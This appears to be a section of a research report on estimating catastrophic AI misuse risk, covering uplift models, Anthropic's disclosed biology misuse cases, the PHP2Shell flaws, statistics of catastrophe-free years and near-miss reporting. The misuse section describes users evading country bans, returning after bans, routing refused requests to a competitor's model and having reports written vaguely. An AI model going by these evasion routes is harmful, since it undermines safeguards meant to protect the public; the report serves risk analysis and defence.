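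Describing a risk in words can also leave the size of a claimed effect unclear. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates how AI-assisted planning could change the factors in catastrophic terrorism with phrases such as "likely or probable" and "realistic possibility", then predicts a "meaningful increase in expected harm", which could mean 10% or a factor of ten. Anthropic had the same problem with its own rules. Anterola and colleagues quote its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where the company conceded that "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons if the old CB-2 wording was taken at face value. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and soon changed the wording. It might still have changed a numerical threshold, but readers could then have seen the size of the change.

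Because Righetti published his model, anyone can redo the calculation and find that the hypothetical trial accounts for a third of the added risk, or that the number of willing attackers matters more than anything a trial could measure. That makes his report more useful than a confident statement that the risk is "low", even if his estimate of 1.05% is wrong by a factor of ten. But the second decimal place is hard to defend, and a company that quoted the figure without its range of 0.15–13% could fairly be accused of false precision.

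Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. If everyone is only a tenth as willing to attack as Righetti supposed, his scenario still adds about 2,400 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $21 billion at the value he places on a life. Screening synthetic DNA orders would still be worth a great deal of money if it worked about as well as the institute's experts expected.

A pass-or-fail limit is much more sensitive to the assumptions behind an estimate. Suppose a company would accept a model that raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by up to 0.5 percentage points. The same laboratory result could then lead to a pass or a fail. On Righetti's central values, the model in his scenario adds one point and fails. If AI changes only what the trial measured, the model adds 0.3 points and passes. If everyone is ten times less willing to attack, the model adds 0.1 points and also passes.

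## Observational evidence: recorded misuse and years without a catastrophe

Righetti's hardest input to estimate was how many people would try to start an epidemic, and no trial can measure that number. AI companies have a little direct evidence about it, because they can read many of the requests people send to their models.

### Suspicious research on Anthropic's platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases range from espionage to fake dating apps, and five involve biological research that could have supported weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

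| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Later edited some of the research documents | Blocked the original requests, but the platform's operator was back within days of a ban |
| Bird flu | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
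| Venoms | Helped build a database and design software | Mostly let the work through |
| Toxins | Helped with computer-based research and progress reports | Mostly let the work through |

In every case, somebody had evaded Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries, and the company banned the accounts it found. But Anthropic did not conclude that anyone was building a weapon. It described the people involved as working scientists, did not assert that they intended harm, and withheld their names and countries. It was suspicious that the first project was planned for a military institute and that the toxin researcher told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. But the same kinds of research can also lead to vaccines and painkillers, and Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

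Anthropic reached a firmer conclusion about access, and now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This is because researchers linked to governments it is worried about routinely get around its controls, and a filter that reads only the request often can't distinguish a drug project from a weapons project.

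Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. It called most of them ordinary civilian science and only some of them notable for possible misuse, but McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity.

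The count of thirty-five efforts a month should not be used to estimate λ, the yearly number of attempts to cause harm, because it includes work such as writing a grant application, which is not an attempt to start an epidemic. It would put λ at about 420, more than 50,000 times Righetti's estimate for capable attacks by very small groups. The count could also miss real attempts, because it covers one company's models and only the users that Anthropic could link to certain institutions, and because the platform in the first case used a service that kept no record of conversations.

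The cases are more informative about safeguards, which most uplift trials remove. The filters limited the bird flu researcher to weaker models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. It based that judgment on the conversations and had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell what the researcher would have managed alone. In the first case, the platform's developer built software that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. That supports the assumption that people switch models when one company blocks them, at least when a middleman makes switching easy.

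None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families, so the cases are weak evidence about what those models could add.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries in the five biological cases, so nobody can place them at the low end of a loss curve and extrapolate. One computer security case did have victims, though the event was much smaller than the very large one many people expected.

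PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew a practical way to attack it, and work on a fix stalled repeatedly. In August 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with the help of AI, demonstrated an attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it 13 days later.

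The models therefore helped turn a neglected theoretical problem into an urgent one, but human researchers ran the audits, and the original clue came from an audit two years earlier. An earlier scan with Claude Mythos hadn't produced the same urgency. AI also added to the maintainers' workload. Between July and mid-October they dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and they used AI to help sort them.

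*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates fit that claim. The first attempted attacks that researchers observed came on October 17, four days before the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). But an earlier attack could have gone unnoticed. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either found the flaws themselves or stolen the details. If they stole them from the people preparing the fix, then the audits that protected most websites also indirectly helped the attackers.

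By October 27 the US government's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were using the flaws, but the feared mass exploitation had not happened (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). More serious findings came within days. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) described how a suspected China-linked group, assisted by AI, had combined the PHP flaws with another one and taken full control of 25 firewall and management servers. Some of the targets had links to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) put the number of firewalls at 24, with targets in four countries.

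Even so, the known damage was small compared with what might have happened. More than 22.6 million systems were potentially vulnerable, yet Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no site running WordPress, the publishing software, had been compromised. Whittaker credited the early delivery of fixes to the largest hosting companies, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and luck, but warned that many servers remained unpatched. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

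Nobody can express the models' contribution as a single loss figure, partly because the costs are of different kinds. In the firewall breaches, attackers caused the harm. But companies and governments also took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). That was a precaution, and its cost depends on how cautious each organization chose to be.

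The attacks that the fixes prevented are even harder to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the emergency cost $500 million and that an attacker who found the flaws first would have done $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did. If the chance of such an attack without the AI-assisted audits was 10%, the audits saved an expected $1 billion, a net benefit of $500 million. If the chance was 1%, they saved an expected $100 million, a net loss of $400 million. Both probabilities seem reasonable, so whether the models did more harm than good depends on which one is assumed.

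Dividing the result among models would also be difficult, because Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day. Removing one team's model would probably have changed very little, because the other team would still have had its tools.

The case also doesn't show how often such an alarm ends in disaster. If similar alarms all have the same chance of leading to mass exploitation, a single alarm that didn't lead to it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any chance up to 95%.

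### What quiet years rule out

The same reasoning applies to years without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, 50 quiet years allow a yearly chance of up to about 6%. That rule is an approximation that fails for short records. The exact 95% upper bound r on the yearly chance, after n independent quiet years, is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Capable AI models have existed for about three years without causing a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with a yearly chance of catastrophe as high as 63%. For the eight months since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the upper bound on the yearly chance is 99%.

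The record can't distinguish between most of the views people actually hold, and an upper bound of 63% doesn't mean that the risk is anywhere near that high. Three years without a catastrophe would have a 99.1% chance of happening if the yearly risk were 0.3% and a 95.6% chance if it were 1.5%, two figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favor the lower one by 51% to 49%. Ruling out 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence would take about 200 years without a catastrophe.

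Years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against extreme predictions. If the yearly chance of catastrophe had been 90%, the chance of three years in a row without one would have been one in 1,000. Such years are less informative about the risks that developers and regulators mostly argue about, which are a few percent or less.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, which is unlikely for AI. The absence of a catastrophe in 2024 is evidence about that year's models, and stronger ones have since replaced them. An attack can take years to prepare, so a project that began with a model's help in 2026 might not become visible until 2028 or later. Waiting for a longer record won't solve this if developers release a new generation every few months.

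Counting each developer separately doesn't help much. Five developers with three catastrophe-free years each have 15 developer-years in total, which lowers the upper bound to 18% per developer per year. But if all five carry that risk independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is again 63%.

### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have also had too few disasters to rely on counting them, so they study events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run such a program since 1979. Power plants must report certain failures and unusual events. For each serious one, analysts take what went wrong as given, then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed and allowed damage to the reactor core. An event is an accident precursor if that chance, or the amount by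 which the event raised it, is at least one in a million.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining was still holding in the pressurized water. No accident followed, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the damage had raised the chance of a core accident by about six in 1,000.

Adding up these probabilities gives a rough accident rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident. In that time it has one precursor with a one in 100 chance of becoming an accident, ten with a one in 1,000 chance and 50 with a one in 10,000 chance. These add up to 0.025 expected accidents, or one per 40,000 reactor-years. The absence of accidents alone would show only that the rate was probably below one per 333 reactor-years.

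The improvement comes from the model of the plant, which adds information about valves, pumps and backup power that a count of accidents leaves out. The estimate will be too low if engineers have overlooked a way a disaster could happen, though they can at least test most of the individual parts.

Anthropic's five case studies are not yet precursors in this sense, because nobody knows what else would have had to go wrong for any of them to end in an attack. To make such estimates, AI developers would have to record several things in a common format:

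- every serious attempt above an agreed threshold, including those that safeguards stopped
- how much of their traffic they monitored, so that a low count doesn't simply reflect poor detection
- how far the user got, which safeguards failed and what finally stopped the attempt
- what the user could already do, and what the model added
- whether the user returned after a ban or moved to another company's model

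They would then have to share these records, probably through a government agency or another trusted body, because details of a failed safeguard could help the next attacker. California's requirement to report serious incidents wouldn't normally cover a request that a filter blocked. Anthropic already passes some findings to authorities and other AI companies, but outsiders can't calculate a rate from a few cases that the company chose as its most notable.

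Sharing would also help companies estimate how many attempts they miss. They could use the method biologists use to estimate animal populations, which is to catch some animals, tag and release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose one company detected 30 groups, another detected 20, and ten groups were on both lists. The first company found half of the second's groups, so it may have found about half of all groups, which suggests a total of 60. Twenty of those would have escaped both companies. The true number would probably be higher, because both companies are likely to catch the careless users and miss the careful ones.

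Better records still wouldn't make it possible to model the risk from biological weapons the way engineers model accidents at a plant. Suppose companies confirmed 20 attempts a year by people who wanted to start an epidemic. If experts thought each attempt would otherwise have had between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of success, the expected number of epidemics prevented would range from one every 50 years to one every 5,000 years. Unlike pumps and valves, attackers also adapt to safeguards, so last year's failure rate may not apply to next year's attempts.

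Cybersecurity is a better place to start, because attempts are frequent and defenders can safely test many of their barriers. The PHP case has a dated record of the discovery, the first known attacks and the fixes. Identifiers for the two flaws began circulating online on October 20, one day before the release. Analysts could estimate how many servers attackers would have reached if the identifiers had leaked a week earlier, when fewer hosting companies might have been ready.
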